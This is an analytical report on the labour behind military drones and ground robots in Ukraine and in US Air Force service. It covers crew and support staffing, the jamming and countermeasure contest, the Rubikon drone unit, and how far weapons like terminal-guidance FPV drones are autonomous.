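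Robert Tollast, a land warfare researcher at RUSI, doubts that robots can hold ground. In RUSI's *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, he compares ground robots to tanks without infantry support. A tank can drive onto a position and shoot at anything its crew can see, but enemy soldiers can hide in nearby buildings and ditches, then wait for it to leave or destroy it from close by. Infantry accompany tanks to search those places. A robot has the same blind spots and thinner armour. Its advantage over a tank is that an army can leave it in place for weeks and accept losing it.

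RAND's objections are more practical. Robots on wheels or tracks cannot climb, jump or wade the way a soldier can. Jamming, terrain or bad weather can cut their radio link. A fibre-optic cable is immune to jamming, but it limits the robot's range and can snap. Starlink has made the link much more reliable, but Ukraine now depends on it, and Tollast told Noone that Russia is working with China on cheaper ways to block the service. More autonomy would reduce the dependence on Starlink, but even robots with the latest machine-vision systems struggle to cross churned-up ground.

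Fedorov, who has since left the defence ministry, seems to agree that the important step is still to come. In September he launched an "Army of Robots" and set a goal of taking a Russian position without infantry within a year, according to YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026). Zelenskyy had announced in April that this had already been done. The goal makes more sense if Fedorov means that infantry would not have to occupy the position afterwards, though he may have wanted only a more convincing demonstration. He also wants a humanoid robot in combat within six months. The Ukrainian army has been sceptical of humanoids, which it considers heavy, expensive and prone to falling over.

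### The infantry tasks that remain

Ground robots most clearly fall short of infantry when searching buildings. NC13 uses robots in combat almost daily, but they cannot clear a building or a trench as an infantry team can. Clearing means opening doors, moving rubble, looking under floors and deciding whether a person inside is a soldier or a resident. A force that doesn't care about the residents can already use explosive robots to blow up the house, but then it has no house left to occupy. The Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* argues that when Russians infiltrate a town, soldiers still have to clear and hold it.

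Soldiers can surrender to a robot, but people still have to deal with the prisoners. *Why Ukraine Remains the World’s Most Innovative War Machine* describes Russian soldiers surrendering to a robot loaded with explosives, after which Ukrainian soldiers put them face down on the ground and took them away. The threat works on soldiers who believe the operator will detonate the robot. It is much less useful for searching prisoners, treating their wounds or guarding them for months, when the captor wants them alive.

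Positions also need constant repair because shelling collapses dugouts and rain floods them. Robots can deliver timber and wire, but soldiers dig out the dugouts and rebuild them. A position that only robots occupy needs less shelter, though people still have to recharge, reload and repair the machines.

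## How many people does it take to fly and support drones?

Three or four soldiers usually operate one FPV drone. Two people control a large American drone such as the Reaper, but keeping one in the air around the clock takes about 100 to 340 people, depending on how much of the supporting organisation is counted. Because drones let armies watch more ground and hit more targets, the American and Russian drone workforces have both grown.

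### The FPV team

The American Prospect reports that getting each FPV drone into position to kill someone takes three to four soldiers with months of training and experience. Units divide the work slightly differently. In Kyiv Post's *World's Best Combat Drone Pilots*, an officer who commands a drone section describes a basic team of pilot, spotter and technician. The pilot wears goggles and sees only the drone's camera feed, so others have to tell him where to go. The Unmanned Systems Forces' vacancy notice *FPV crew navigator* lists the navigator's duties as studying the terrain and routes, identifying targets during the flight, and recording the results.

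Someone also has to arm the drone. Ukraine's K-2 unit calls this person a spotter too, although the job is closer to a sapper's. According to Euromaidan Press' *New “spotter” specialists join Ukraine’s drone combat teams after two-week training* (2025), K-2's spotters learn to handle explosives in two weeks, then fit the warheads at the pilot's position so the pilot can concentrate on flying.

Some missions need more people. RSI Europe, a drone manufacturer, describes a second operator who flies a relay drone to maintain the radio link, landing it to change the batteries and relaunching it until the mission ends. A mobile team also needs a driver. Smaller teams can work, but they fly fewer missions and make more mistakes. The company's rule is one full team per FPV drone, so flying six at once takes six teams and a coordinator. Software that lets one operator direct many drones would remove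 the need for a full team per drone.

The teams also need people to bring them supplies. StrategyPage's *Morale* says that a team keeps dozens of drones in its bunker and can use dozens on a busy day, and that bringing up replacements is the most dangerous job. Workshops further back need staff too. The Unmanned Systems Forces, the separate drone branch of Ukraine's military, recruit laboratory engineers and technicians as well as pilots. Their *FPV crew assistant operator* promises recruits up to three months of training, which requires instructors. Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025) count the volunteers, charities and drone schools that support the soldiers as part of "the crew".

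Factories employ still more people. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)* (Molloy, 2026) reports that seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022, and that by 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones. The armed forces used about 10,000 drones a month in 2024 and more than 200,000 a month in 2025. Nobody seems to have added up all this labor. *Supporting and integrating Ukraine’s unmanned systems training into Europe’s Security Architecture* (Gill and Matlack, 2026) reports that Ukraine has trained tens of thousands of operators, but that researchers have long neglected how unmanned systems are staffed.

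Flying a drone from a few kilometres behind the infantry is dangerous. In some sectors, drone crews die in higher numbers than infantry, according to The American Prospect. This doesn't necessarily mean that a pilot runs a greater risk than a rifleman, since some sectors have only a handful of riflemen left. But both armies now target drone crews, so an army that moves a soldier from a trench to a drone team still has to plan on replacing him.

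### The drone forces of Ukraine and Russia

In 2025 the Unmanned Systems Forces made up about 2% of Ukraine's military. Their commander, Robert Brovdi, credited them with 35% of verified enemy losses and wanted to expand them to 5% of the military, according to *Madyar announces recruitment for Unmanned Systems Forces*. He opened 15,000 new posts. Estimates of how many people he already had depend on the size of the whole military. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine’s Drone Forces Will Be Double-Trouble for Russia* uses a total of about 600,000, while other estimates are close to a million. A 2.2% share would be 13,200 people on the first figure and 22,000 on the second. The smaller number fits the recruitment drive better, because adding the 15,000 new posts gives 28,200, nearly 5% of 600,000.

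Some of Ukraine's drone crews, possibly most, serve outside the branch. Ordinary brigades have their own drone companies, as Molloy notes, and in some assault units drones make up more than 60% of deployed assets.

Filling the new posts takes people from a small pool. Brovdi told UNITED24 Media that Ukrainians who wanted to fight were already fighting or dead, and that he did not expect many volunteers in 2026. The same 15,000 people could have filled about 15% of the army's shortage of trained infantry. They may well be more useful in drone teams, and some would never have agreed to serve in a trench, but the army still has to find them.

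Russia's expansion is larger. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said in April 2026 that Russia's Unmanned Systems Forces had 101,000 people and planned to have 165,500 by the end of the year, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russia plans to increase its Unmanned Systems Forces to 165,500* (2026). A month later Brovdi put the number at 114,000. *Russia plans to expand UAV units to a force of 168,000 troops* (Buderatskyi and Protz, 2026) reports his estimate that the force had grown by 28,000 in four months and could reach 168,000. At the same pace, 7,000 a month, it would reach roughly that size by the end of December. All of these numbers come from Ukrainian officials, who want more drones and people themselves, but the numbers agree fairly well.

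Russia's defence ministry is recruiting students and technically skilled young people for the work, according to UNN's *Russia plans to double the number of drone units*. At one technical college, students can sign up for a fixed term launching Geran long-range drones, Lapaiev (2026) reports in *Russia’s Summer Push for Donbas Faces Troop Shortages and Ukrainian Innovation*. Russia's overall recruitment, already below its losses, fell by around 20% in the first quarter of 2026, so it can expand its drone force by 64,500 people only by taking recruits whom other branches also need. Russia's plans fit The American Prospect's conclusion that, without true machine autonomy, drones "simply move manpower around".

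### People per target

Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drone forces aim to reach 5% of total military* reports that in August the drone branch was responsible for over 21,000 of 60,000 verified targets. If Brovdi's percentages are right, and 2.2% of the military accounts for 35% of the targets, each member of the branch accounts for about 24 times as many as the average soldier elsewhere. That average includes many soldiers, such as medics and the infantry who spot targets for the pilots, who are not trying to hit anything themselves.

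The labor behind each target is a more useful measure, though the available numbers allow only a rough estimate. Suppose each member of the branch works 200 hours a month. With 13,200 members, the August total comes to about 125 hours of work per verified target:

13,200 × 200 ÷ 21,000 ≈ 126

With 22,000 members it would be about 210 hours.

FPV teams spend much less time on their own sorties. In 2025 Ukraine used roughly 200,000 drones a month, or about 3.3 for each of the 60,000 targets verified in August. If a team of four spends an hour on each drone, each target takes about 13 person-hours. This assumes that drones hit all the targets, and the hour per sortie is a guess, but even two hours would bring the total to only about 27. The other hundred or more person-hours go to reconnaissance, long-range drones, repairs, training, staff work, waiting for targets, and missions that produce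 no verified target. Counting only the team in the bunker could therefore miss most of the labor.

To know whether FPV drones need fewer people than artillery, we would need the same calculation for artillery. It would have to include the gun crew, the number of shells per verified hit, the soldiers who haul the shells, and the observers who find the target and correct the fire. Many of those observers are now drone crews, so some of the labor belongs to both weapons. An FPV drone also carries far less explosive than a heavy shell, so a fair comparison would have to use targets that either could destroy. Ukraine's statistics show that drones have become the main killer, but without these figures we can't tell whether drones need fewer people than artillery to do the same damage.

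### One Reaper, day and night

The staffing of American drones is much better documented. The Predator, which the US Air Force retired in 2018, and its larger successor, the Reaper, can watch an area for most of a day and fire missiles. *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), uses the Air Force's unit, the combat line, which is a near-continuous 24-hour presence over a region, including the flights there and back.

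CSIS's *Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force*, a 2021 study from a Washington think tank, breaks down the aircraft and people needed for a typical line. A line takes four aircraft, so that one can be over the target while others are on the way, in maintenance or waiting. In the United States, 49 people work in mission control, including ten pilots and ten sensor operators, who aim the cameras. Ten pilots are needed because the pilot's seat has to be filled 168 hours a week, and work limits and rest requirements allow each pilot to cover only about 17 of those hours.

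Another 59 people work at the airfield the drones fly from. A signal sent to the aircraft through a satellite in high orbit takes more than half a second to make the round trip. That is too long for landing by hand, so three pilots and three sensor operators at the airfield take over for take-off and landing. Most of the rest are mechanics. In total, keeping one drone on station takes 108 people, more than half of them maintainers.

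That number doesn't include the people who watch the video. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* gives about 170 people per Predator or Reaper patrol. The most commonly quoted figure is 168 for a Predator. UASIT (2012) takes it from a newspaper report in an internet forum thread, *Contractors, UAVs, and the future of war*. The U.S. Air Force's *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial combat air patrol capabilities* puts the figure at nearly 200. The Guardian's 2015 graphic, *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area*, lists a patrol's staff by job, and its entries add up to 212.

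| Job, for one 24-hour patrol | People |
|---|---|
| Pilots | 14 |
| Sensor operators | 14 |
| Mission coordinators | 10 |
| Maintenance | 77 |
| Video crew | 30 |
| Signals intelligence | 12 |
| Weapons and tactics | 16 |
| Leadership | 39 |
| Total | 212 |

Only 28 of the 212, or 13%, fly the aircraft or operate its sensors. Clausen's *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial combat air patrol capabilities* describes what some of the others do before take-off. Operations staff find crews, ground stations and an airfield, and check that the crew is qualified to use the chosen weapons. An intelligence analyst briefs the crew on the terrain, local armed groups and possible targets. Forecasters check the weather, which affects these drones more than it does fighters or airliners. Airmen from more than 30 career fields support the patrols, and the Air Force also uses civilian contractors.

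### Compared with a fighter

The newspaper report that gave 168 people for a Predator said that an F-16 fighter needs fewer than 100 per mission. This comparison overstates the drone's relative need for staff, because the 168 people keep it in the air for 24 hours, while a fighter's mission usually lasts only a few hours. Staffing per squadron is easier to compare. *The U.S. Military's Force Structure* (2021), from the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), estimates the military personnel needed for 12 aircraft of each type, including supporting units and a share of the Air Force's administration.

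| Aircraft | Personnel for 12 aircraft | Directly in the unit | Total per aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-9 Reaper drone | 1,020 | 380 | 85 |
| F-16 fighter | 1,260 | 420 | 105 |
| RQ-4 Global Hawk drone | 1,600 | 290 | 133 |
| F-35 fighter | 3,070 | 470 | 256 |

The Reaper squadron needs 19% fewer people than the F-16 squadron, while a squadron of Global Hawks, which are high-altitude surveillance drones, needs more. Removing the pilot from the cockpit saves few people because fighter squadrons never had many pilots compared with mechanics and support staff. Twelve Reapers are enough for three combat lines, so CBO's estimate is equivalent to 340 people per line, three times CSIS's count of people in mission control and at the airfield. CBO's figure still excludes civilians, contractors and the analysts who process the video.

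CBO's *Usage Patterns and Costs of Unmanned Aerial Systems* finds that drones fly about twice as many hours a year as crewed surveillance aircraft, at a lower cost per hour, though the military loses them at a considerably higher rate. If a drone squadron and a crewed squadron employ the same number of people, the drones provide each hour of surveillance with about half the labor, which counts as substituting machines for people.

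The Air Force used the saving to fly more drones, not to employ fewer people. It flew 33 combat lines in 2008 and 60 in 2015, and the number of drone pilots rose from 1,366 in 2013 to 1,768 in 2019, according to GAO. The U-2, a crewed spy plane, kept flying 16,000 to 17,000 hours a year while the Global Hawk, a drone that can do many of the same jobs, reached 32,000, according to CSIS. By 2017 Predators and Reapers were flying about six times as many hours as all crewed surveillance aircraft combined. The drones mostly met requests that the Air Force had previously turned down, and commanders responded by asking for more.

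CSIS concluded that drone crews had added to the Air Force's personnel rather than replacing anyone, even though it had financial support from General Atomics, which makes the Reaper. At CBO's ratio of 85 people per aircraft, the 275 Reapers that the Air Force planned to field in 2021 would need about 23,000 people. The Air Force has had trouble finding enough crews. In September 2019 it had 1,320 pilots for 1,652 authorised posts and 919 sensor operators for 1,277.

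Better software could reduce these numbers. In *Air Force Wants to Decrease Manning for Its UAVs* (2018), Lieutenant General Steven Kwast said he was working on a plan for more surveillance with fewer people and less money. CSIS suggested automatic take-off and landing, which the Army already used, and simpler controls that would let one person fly the drone and aim its cameras. Automatic landing would remove six of the 108 people in a line. Even if software did everything that pilots and sensor operators do, 82 would remain, most of them mechanics. Software that watches video might replace more people, because about 160 of the roughly 260 people needed for a Global Hawk patrol are imagery analysts.

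In *Staffing for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations*, Norton (2016) warned that the Pentagon's staffing methods would become unsupportable as drones multiplied. Norton found that the largest savings would come from having civilian officials, rather than uniformed personnel, do work such as launching drones and flying them to their operating areas. This would cost less but take about as many people. In 2026 the Air Force was still adding Reaper units, having reactivated a squadron in Nevada (Task & Purpose, 2026).

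### Strikes from over the horizon

Large drones let a government attack people in a country where it has no ground force. An attack launched from outside such a country is called an over-the-horizon strike. The United States has used drones to kill suspected terrorists in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, with far fewer people than an invasion would take.

The farther a drone's airfield is from its target, the more flights it takes to watch the target continuously. Suppose a drone can fly for 16 hours. If its airfield is an hour away, it can spend 14 of them watching the target. If the nearest government willing to host it is four hours away, it can spend eight, and continuous coverage takes nearly twice as many flights, with more aircraft and maintenance. The attacker also still needs a host, because the mechanics and launch crews have to live and work within range, and a neighbouring government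 can tell them to leave.

Knowing whom to strike is harder. A camera can follow a man from one house to another, but it can't show his name or what he plans to do. An attacker with soldiers in the country can question people, search the house and pay informants nearby. Without soldiers there, it relies more on intercepted calls, local partners and video. Air Force Reserve Command says that imagery analysts can tell a woman holding a child from a man holding a gun, but that doesn't tell them who the man is. In August 2021, as American forces were leaving Afghanistan, the US military mistook an aid worker in Kabul for an Islamic State attacker and killed ten civilians, including seven children, in a drone strike.

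Drone strikes can do lasting damage to an armed group. CBO considers drones very effective against small numbers of targets, partly because a drone that finds someone can attack before he disappears. The threat of strikes also forces leaders to hide and avoid communicating, which makes it hard for them to command. Mullah Omar, the Taliban's leader, lived in such seclusion that most people, including some Taliban members, did not learn of his death for two years. But CBO doubts the strategic value of killing individuals, because many organisations replace them quickly, and strikes in countries that are not at war with the United States can make people there more hostile to it. Reapers would also struggle against modern air defences, so these campaigns have depended on opponents who have none.

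Drones do the finding and striking, which are two of the eight tasks involved in fighting and occupying. The other six depend little on drones, as the Taliban's history shows. Mullah Omar's seclusion did not prevent the movement from taking Kabul in 2021. In July 2022, with no American troops in the country, a US drone killed al-Qaeda's leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, in a house in central Kabul, but the Taliban went on running its police, courts and ministries.

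## How much human work does the contest between drones and countermeasures demand?

In Ukraine, each army studies the other's drones and keeps finding new ways to stop them. Keeping drones useful there takes programmers, signals analysts, repair technicians and instructors as well as the crews who fly them. Crews and their support staff still make up most of the workforce. In Rubikon, Russia's elite drone organisation, only about one person in twenty works in research.

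For a study published by the Australian Army's research centre, Molloy interviewed 38 people, including Ukrainian soldiers, drone makers and Australian officials, about the war between June 2024 and June 2026. They said innovation takes weeks rather than months. Molloy recommends that Australia upgrade its counter-drone equipment at a similar pace, changing frequencies and tactics every day, introducing new hardware and software every six weeks, and doing a full update every six months.

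The interviews show how often people change their equipment but not how long each advantage lasts, which varies a great deal. In CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War*, the retired Australian general Mick Ryan reports that a new way of getting long-range drones past Russian air defences can be out of date in a week or two. Fibre-optic drones, however, have been immune to jamming for more than two and a half years.

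### From radio to cable

In 2023 most FPV drones used two radio bands, around 868 and 915 MHz, and sent back analogue video. A soldier who tuned a receiver to the right frequency could watch the video and see where the drone was heading. A jammer could stop the drone by transmitting noise on the band it used.

Pilots and drone makers responded by changing frequencies. By 2025 FPV drones were using anything from 300 to 1,200 MHz, and many had digital video links that hopped between frequencies. Jammers then had to cover a much wider range, and armies needed more of them. They also needed more power. A 20-watt module could work in 2022-23, but by 2026 modules below about 50 watts per channel were often not worth using, which means more batteries for soldiers to charge and carry. According to Molloy, systems that had worked a few months earlier no longer did.

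Pilots as well as engineers have found ways around jamming. A Russian jammer called Shtora transmits for 15 seconds and then pauses, and Ukrainian pilots learned to exploit the pauses. Officers also have to tell drone crews where their own side is jamming, because it can bring down their drones.

On 7 March 2024 the Ukrainian radio expert Serhiy Beskrestnov documented Russian FPV drones that unwound a thin optical cable behind them. Commands and video travelled through the cable, so the drones gave off no radio signal to detect or jam. Ukrainians copied the idea within a week, but producing the drones in quantity took much longer. One manufacturer told Molloy that his company had built a fibre-optic drone in 2022, when 500 metres of cable cost $1,000, and that large-scale production of the fibre began only in 2024-25. In October 2025, Ryan found that Russia still led in developing and using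 these drones.

Neither army has found an electronic countermeasure to cable-guided drones. Soldiers instead shoot at them with shotguns and hang nets in their way. The spool is heavy, and the cable can snag on trees or tangle with other drones' cables. Even so, the drones' usual range was 15 to 25 km in January 2026, and some have since reportedly flown 40 to 50 km.

Defending a city against FPV drones takes a lot of manual work. Куліш (2026), in *What's it like to fight against Rubicon, elite Russian drone unit*, reports that Russian FPV drones first reached the edge of Kharkiv in autumn 2025. The city began hanging nets inside its limits almost a year later, and municipal workers are already repairing nets damaged by snow. A fibre-optic drone still flew over the city centre on 1 December 2026.

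Programmers have been working on another way around jamming, called terminal guidance. Software steers the drone through its last seconds of flight, so it can still hit its target if it loses the radio link. In mid-2026, Molloy considered such drones immature and unreliable at scale, and a pilot still has to fly most of them close to the target.

### Drones against drones

In February 2024 a Ukrainian unit destroyed a fixed-wing drone with an FPV drone for the first time. Ukraine made 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025. Each costs $1,000 to $5,000, far less than an air defence missile, and interceptors now destroy about a third of the Russian aerial targets that Ukraine brings down. Russia has built interceptors too, so Ukrainian units have had to find ways to protect their reconnaissance drones. Russia has also introduced jet-powered versions of the Shahed, its main long-range attack drone,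 which are faster and harder to intercept.

Interceptors are cheap, but they need people to operate them. One experienced operator told Molloy that success depends on two crews working together, one reading the radar and the other flying the interceptor. An interceptor that can catch a Shahed cannot catch a slow reconnaissance drone, so units need several types. This operator's brigade uses 14 types, and somebody has to learn to fly and repair each one.

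Remote control might reduce the number of pilots needed. In March 2026 Ukrainian operators first shot down Shahed drones with remotely controlled interceptors, and the defence ministry now wants pilots to work from Kyiv, Lviv or even abroad. Russia rarely attacks every region at once, so a pilot tied to one launch site may spend most nights waiting, while a pilot in Kyiv could take over an interceptor wherever drones are coming in. A smaller group of pilots could cover the whole country, although technicians would still have to prepare the interceptors at each site.

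### Rubikon and the hunt for operators

An army can also stop drones by killing the people who fly them. Molloy calls the drone operator "target #1". The enemy can locate an antenna by its signals, so crews place antennas at a distance from the operator, which gives them more cable to lay and more equipment to hide.

Hunting operators also takes many people. In the summer of 2025 a Russian army near Kupiansk assigned up to 60 drone crews to an area reaching 25 km behind the Ukrainian front, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute. Their priority targets included antennas, signal repeaters, satellite terminals and jammers. Another eight crews looked for drone launch sites and supply centres 25 to 35 km behind the front.

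Rubikon became the best-known of the hunters. Russia's defence minister, Andrei Belousov, founded it in August 2024 to combine research, purchasing, training and combat in one organisation. It took experienced crews from front-line units and paid them as much as special forces. In Kursk, the Russian region that Ukraine had partly occupied, its fibre-optic drones cut the main Ukrainian supply road. Rob Lee told RFE/RL that this was a key reason Russia recovered nearly all of the region in February and March 2025.

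By October, front-line commanders were telling Ryan that Russia had a slight lead in drones, partly because Rubikon had transformed the targeting of Ukrainian control centres. The Kyiv Independent's *Deadly, elite, and scaling* also concluded that Ukraine had in effect lost its advantage.

By August 2025 at the latest, Ukraine had begun targeting Rubikon, the Russian drone force that hunts Ukrainian drone crews. The Institute for the Study of War judges that this campaign had greatly weakened Rubikon by early 2026, and that Ukraine had regained the overall advantage in drones by May. If so, Russia's lead lasted less than a year. The institute expects Ukraine's lead to last only until Russia adapts.

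It is hard to tell how much of Rubikon's decline was due to the killings, because Rubikon was also growing too fast. According to FPRI's *Inside Rubicon* (2026), by Lee and Dmytro Putiata, it expanded from 1,450 people in 2025 to about 5,000 in 2026, which lowered the quality of its recruits. Militarnyi's *Rapid Expansion Brings Systemic Problems to Russia’s Rubikon Center* adds that Rubikon's commander left to lead a new drone brigade and took about 600 specialists with him. Rubikon has filled some of its gaps with specialists from front-line brigades, leaving those brigades with fewer good pilots. Russia can make drones much faster than it can train replacements for these pilots.

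Ukrainian forces have continued to hunt Russian drone operators. Andrii Biletskyi, whose corps carried out Operation Vivaldi, says it used drones without limit on every Rubikon position it found and that the unit's morale fell sharply (Zoria, 2026, *Russia’s Rubicon hunts Ukrainian drone pilots*), though he has an interest in presenting the operation as a success. In November Ukraine reported hitting four Russian drone control posts in one day, one of them Rubikon's (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it struck four Russian drone control posts in a day*). Operators far from the front aren't necessarily safe either. Focus's *Охота на охотников* (2026) describes a strike on a base for Rubikon operators in Berdiansk, 107 km behind the front.

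Rubikon is still dangerous. A Ukrainian air defence officer told Куліш that its arrival at the border near Kharkiv explains the latest surge of attacks on the city. He thinks new crews are hunting civilians there as a kind of final exam. Ukrainian jammers can't yet reliably block the frequencies these crews use, and engineers are working on a countermeasure.

### Who does the adapting

Lee and Putiata's research describes the staffing of Rubikon, a drone organisation, in unusual detail. Of its 5,000 or so people, about 175 work in headquarters, 270 in research and 700 in training, according to Militarnyi. That leaves about 3,850 at the front. Rubikon's researchers write software, work on computer vision, analyse radio signals, take enemy equipment apart and test new drones in the field.

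Most of the others serve in detachments, each with 474 authorised posts. The table combines breakdowns from Militarnyi and from Inside Unmanned Systems' *What Russia’s Rubicon Drone Units Reveal About the Future of Massed Effects*.

| Part of a Rubikon detachment | Posts |
|---|---|
| Quadcopter FPV teams | 106 |
| Fixed-wing FPV teams | 72 |
| Longer-range reconnaissance and strike teams | 69 |
| Reconnaissance teams | 35 |
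| Radar, jamming and signals intelligence | 29 |
| Headquarters | 39 |
| Repair and maintenance | 46 |
| Ordnance, communications, transport and medical | 78 |
| Total | 474 |

Just over half of the posts are in the strike teams. The repair company has 46 people, or one for every FPV team, and includes a 3D-printing lab and a team that maintains electronic warfare equipment. Many detachments are probably well below full strength, since Rubikon as a whole has filled only 5,000 of its 9,000 posts.

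Ukraine spreads this work more widely. In most units, drone pilots also help modify the drones, according to Zagorodnyuk's *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026). Units have their own repair shops, stocks of components and small production lines, and some run informal research teams. When a modification works, they pass it on through personal contacts and messaging groups. Manufacturers stay in constant touch with the units and change their designs in response. *Rubicon Reveals Limits of Russia's Drone Centralization* (2026), from the Jamestown Foundation, argues that this approach makes Ukraine more adaptable, while Russia can mobilise resources faster but struggles to keep innovating.

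Ukraine's workshop staff are hard to count because many are also pilots. Zagorodnyuk, a former defence minister, puts drone units as a whole at 20% of the force, which would be 120,000 people in a military of 600,000, or 200,000 in one of a million. According to Molloy, a drone platoon for one battalion takes about 30 people, and equipping three battalions can require close to 100 more at brigade level for coordination, supply and command.

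### Could software do this work?

AI systems now write much of the software at the leading AI laboratories, and they could presumably write it for drones and jammers too. But if they replaced all 270 of Rubikon's researchers, Rubikon would still need about 4,730 people. The actual reduction would be smaller, because some of the researchers' work is physical, such as collecting the wreckage of a new enemy drone so that it can be analysed.

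However, armies might need fewer technicians for each drone than they do now if software did more of the work. A programmer who improves a drone's radio software can send the update to thousands of drones at once. Some newer jammers detect which frequency an incoming drone is using and jam only that one, so nobody has to choose the frequency by hand.

Workshops have to fit new hardware to each drone separately. An AI system might design a better antenna in an afternoon, but people would still have to manufacture it, test it near the front and install it. If designs improved faster, workshops might have to refit their drones more often, and would then need more people.

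Ukraine's experience shows that two armies with today's machines need a great many people to keep up with each other. Robots might eventually change motors, solder circuit boards and collect wreckage, so adaptation may not always need people.

The amount of work also depends on the opponent. Russia and Ukraine both have engineers, factories and access to Chinese components. A conqueror that had destroyed its enemy's factories would probably have fewer new drones and jammers to counter. Resistance groups might still adapt hobby drones and cheap radio parts, as Ukrainians did early in the war.

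## How autonomous are the weapons in use today?

Most drones that attack people and vehicles in Ukraine still have one pilot each, though software now flies some of them for the last few hundred metres. A few Ukrainian units let one operator run three to eight drones at a time. Ukrainian investigators believe that Russia has started using drones that choose their own targets. People still load, launch and repair the drones, however autonomous they are in the air.

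### What the human still does

The word "autonomous" covers very different weapons. The Pentagon calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human help. Ukraine has no legal definition, and Ukrainians often call any unmanned vehicle autonomous, according to Kateryna Bondar's 2025 CSIS study, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Sorting weapons by what the human still does is more useful for estimating labor.

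| What the human still does | Examples | Pilots needed in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Steers throughout | Most FPV drones, Ukraine's sea drones | One per drone |
| Picks the target and lets software finish | FPV drones with terminal guidance, Harop, newer Lancets | One per drone |
| Approves targets that software proposes | Drones with target-recognition modules | One per drone |
| Launches a weapon that searches an area alone | Harpy and, by Ukrainian accounts, some Russian drones | None |
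| Supervises several weapons | Ukrainian bomber, cargo and strike drones with group-control software | One for several drones |
| Does nothing after activation | Mines | None |

The table is not a strict scale, because an operator who supervises several drones may still aim each one himself. Neither a searching drone nor a mine needs a pilot, but whoever launches the drone chooses the area and the hour, and it runs out of fuel or battery the same day. Mines, which It Can Think's *Automating the Kill Chain* calls a crude version of an autonomous weapon, go on killing people for decades.

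Weapons that humans steer throughout can be very effective. Operators on shore use satellite links to guide Ukraine's sea drones, which are small boats full of explosives. The drones helped Ukraine destroy or damage roughly 30% of the naval forces centred on Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Kasapoğlu argues in *Ukraine's Drone War* that relying on operators let Ukraine use the boats in combat sooner than it could have developed fully autonomous ones.

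Loitering munitions, which circle an area until they or their operators pick a target, appear at several levels of the table. Israel's Harpy searches for radar signals and dives on the transmitter without a person approving the target. The later Harop carries a camera, and an operator normally picks the target from the video. Operators of Russia's Lancet also find targets by camera, though newer versions can reportedly lock on for the final approach. The Harpy could work without an operator decades ago because an active radar emits a signal that is easy to recognise, while a drone that hunts trucks has to recognise them in images because they emit nothing so distinctive.

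### Letting software finish the flight

Terminal guidance takes over after a pilot has chosen the target. With VGI-9, one of the most widely used systems in Ukraine, the pilot flies the drone to the area and searches for a target on the video feed. If jamming cuts the radio link, a cruise-control mode holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed zone. Once the pilot has confirmed a target, he locks onto it, and the software steers the drone into the target. If the link still works, he can adjust the drone's course slightly to hit a weak spot.

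A drone that can lock on to its target avoids some of the main reasons pilots miss. The signal can lag by two or three seconds, in which time a truck at 40 km/h moves 22 to 33 metres. The portable jammers that protect valuable Russian equipment reach about 200 to 300 metres, so a pilot often loses the link just before impact. A drone that has locked on from farther away can still steer itself to the target.

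CSIS gives these success rates:

| Who flies the last stretch | Missions that succeed |
|---|---|
| Typical FPV pilot | 10–15% |
| Highly skilled FPV pilot | 30–50% |
| Software, after the pilot has picked the target | 70–80% |

The figures come from interviews with Ukrainian soldiers, officials and manufacturers, some of whom sell the software, not from a controlled test. A hit means only that the drone lands within what operators call a "reasonable radius", so it will probably strike the tank, but not necessarily where the armour is thin.

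CSIS concludes that guidance makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, which fits a success rate of about 20% without it. For skilled pilots, the table implies an improvement of only 1.4 to 2.7 times. Maksym Savanevskyi of The Fourth Law, which sells a guidance module, claims an improvement of two to four times, according to Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers*. Molloy still found guided drones unreliable at scale in mid-2026, so the success rate with guidance is probably below 70 to 80% in many units.

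Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it acquired that year. Bondar estimated that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance (Breaking Defense, 2025), though Ukraine had not published a target.

Guided drones miss less often, so each target takes less work. CSIS reports that a target often takes one or two guided drones instead of eight or nine, which roughly matches the success rates. If a four-person team spends an hour on each drone, the labor falls from 32–36 person-hours per target to 4–8. The average saving is probably smaller, because Ukraine seems to use only about 3.3 FPV drones per verified target. Each drone still needs a pilot to fly it to the area and find something to hit. With guidance, an army could hit the same number of targets with fewer teams, but Ukraine and Russia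 have both kept adding teams.

Guidance also makes pilots easier to replace, which helps an army whose pilots the enemy is targeting. According to CSIS, soldiers can learn to use it in 30 minutes to a day, compared with months for ordinary FPV flying.

### Software that finds the target

Some modules also scan the video and mark possible targets for the pilot to approve. The manufacturer of one, the ZIR kit, told CSIS that it recognises infantry, trucks, air defence systems and tanks, locks on from 1 km away and can fly up to 3 km without a pilot. A soldier told RFE/RL in October 2026 that AI similarly detects a target from a kilometre away and puts a square around it, even when the pilot might not see it. The Fourth Law makes a module for interceptor pilots that marks Shaheds at twice the distance at which the human eye can see them.

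Recognition software also creates some work, because engineers have to retrain it as the enemy changes its decoys and camouflage. Adapting the ZIR kit to a new drone takes several weeks to a month. AI may save the most labor in intelligence work rather than in flying. CSIS reports that it replaces 99% of the human labor in analysing sound and text for intelligence.

### Drones that search alone

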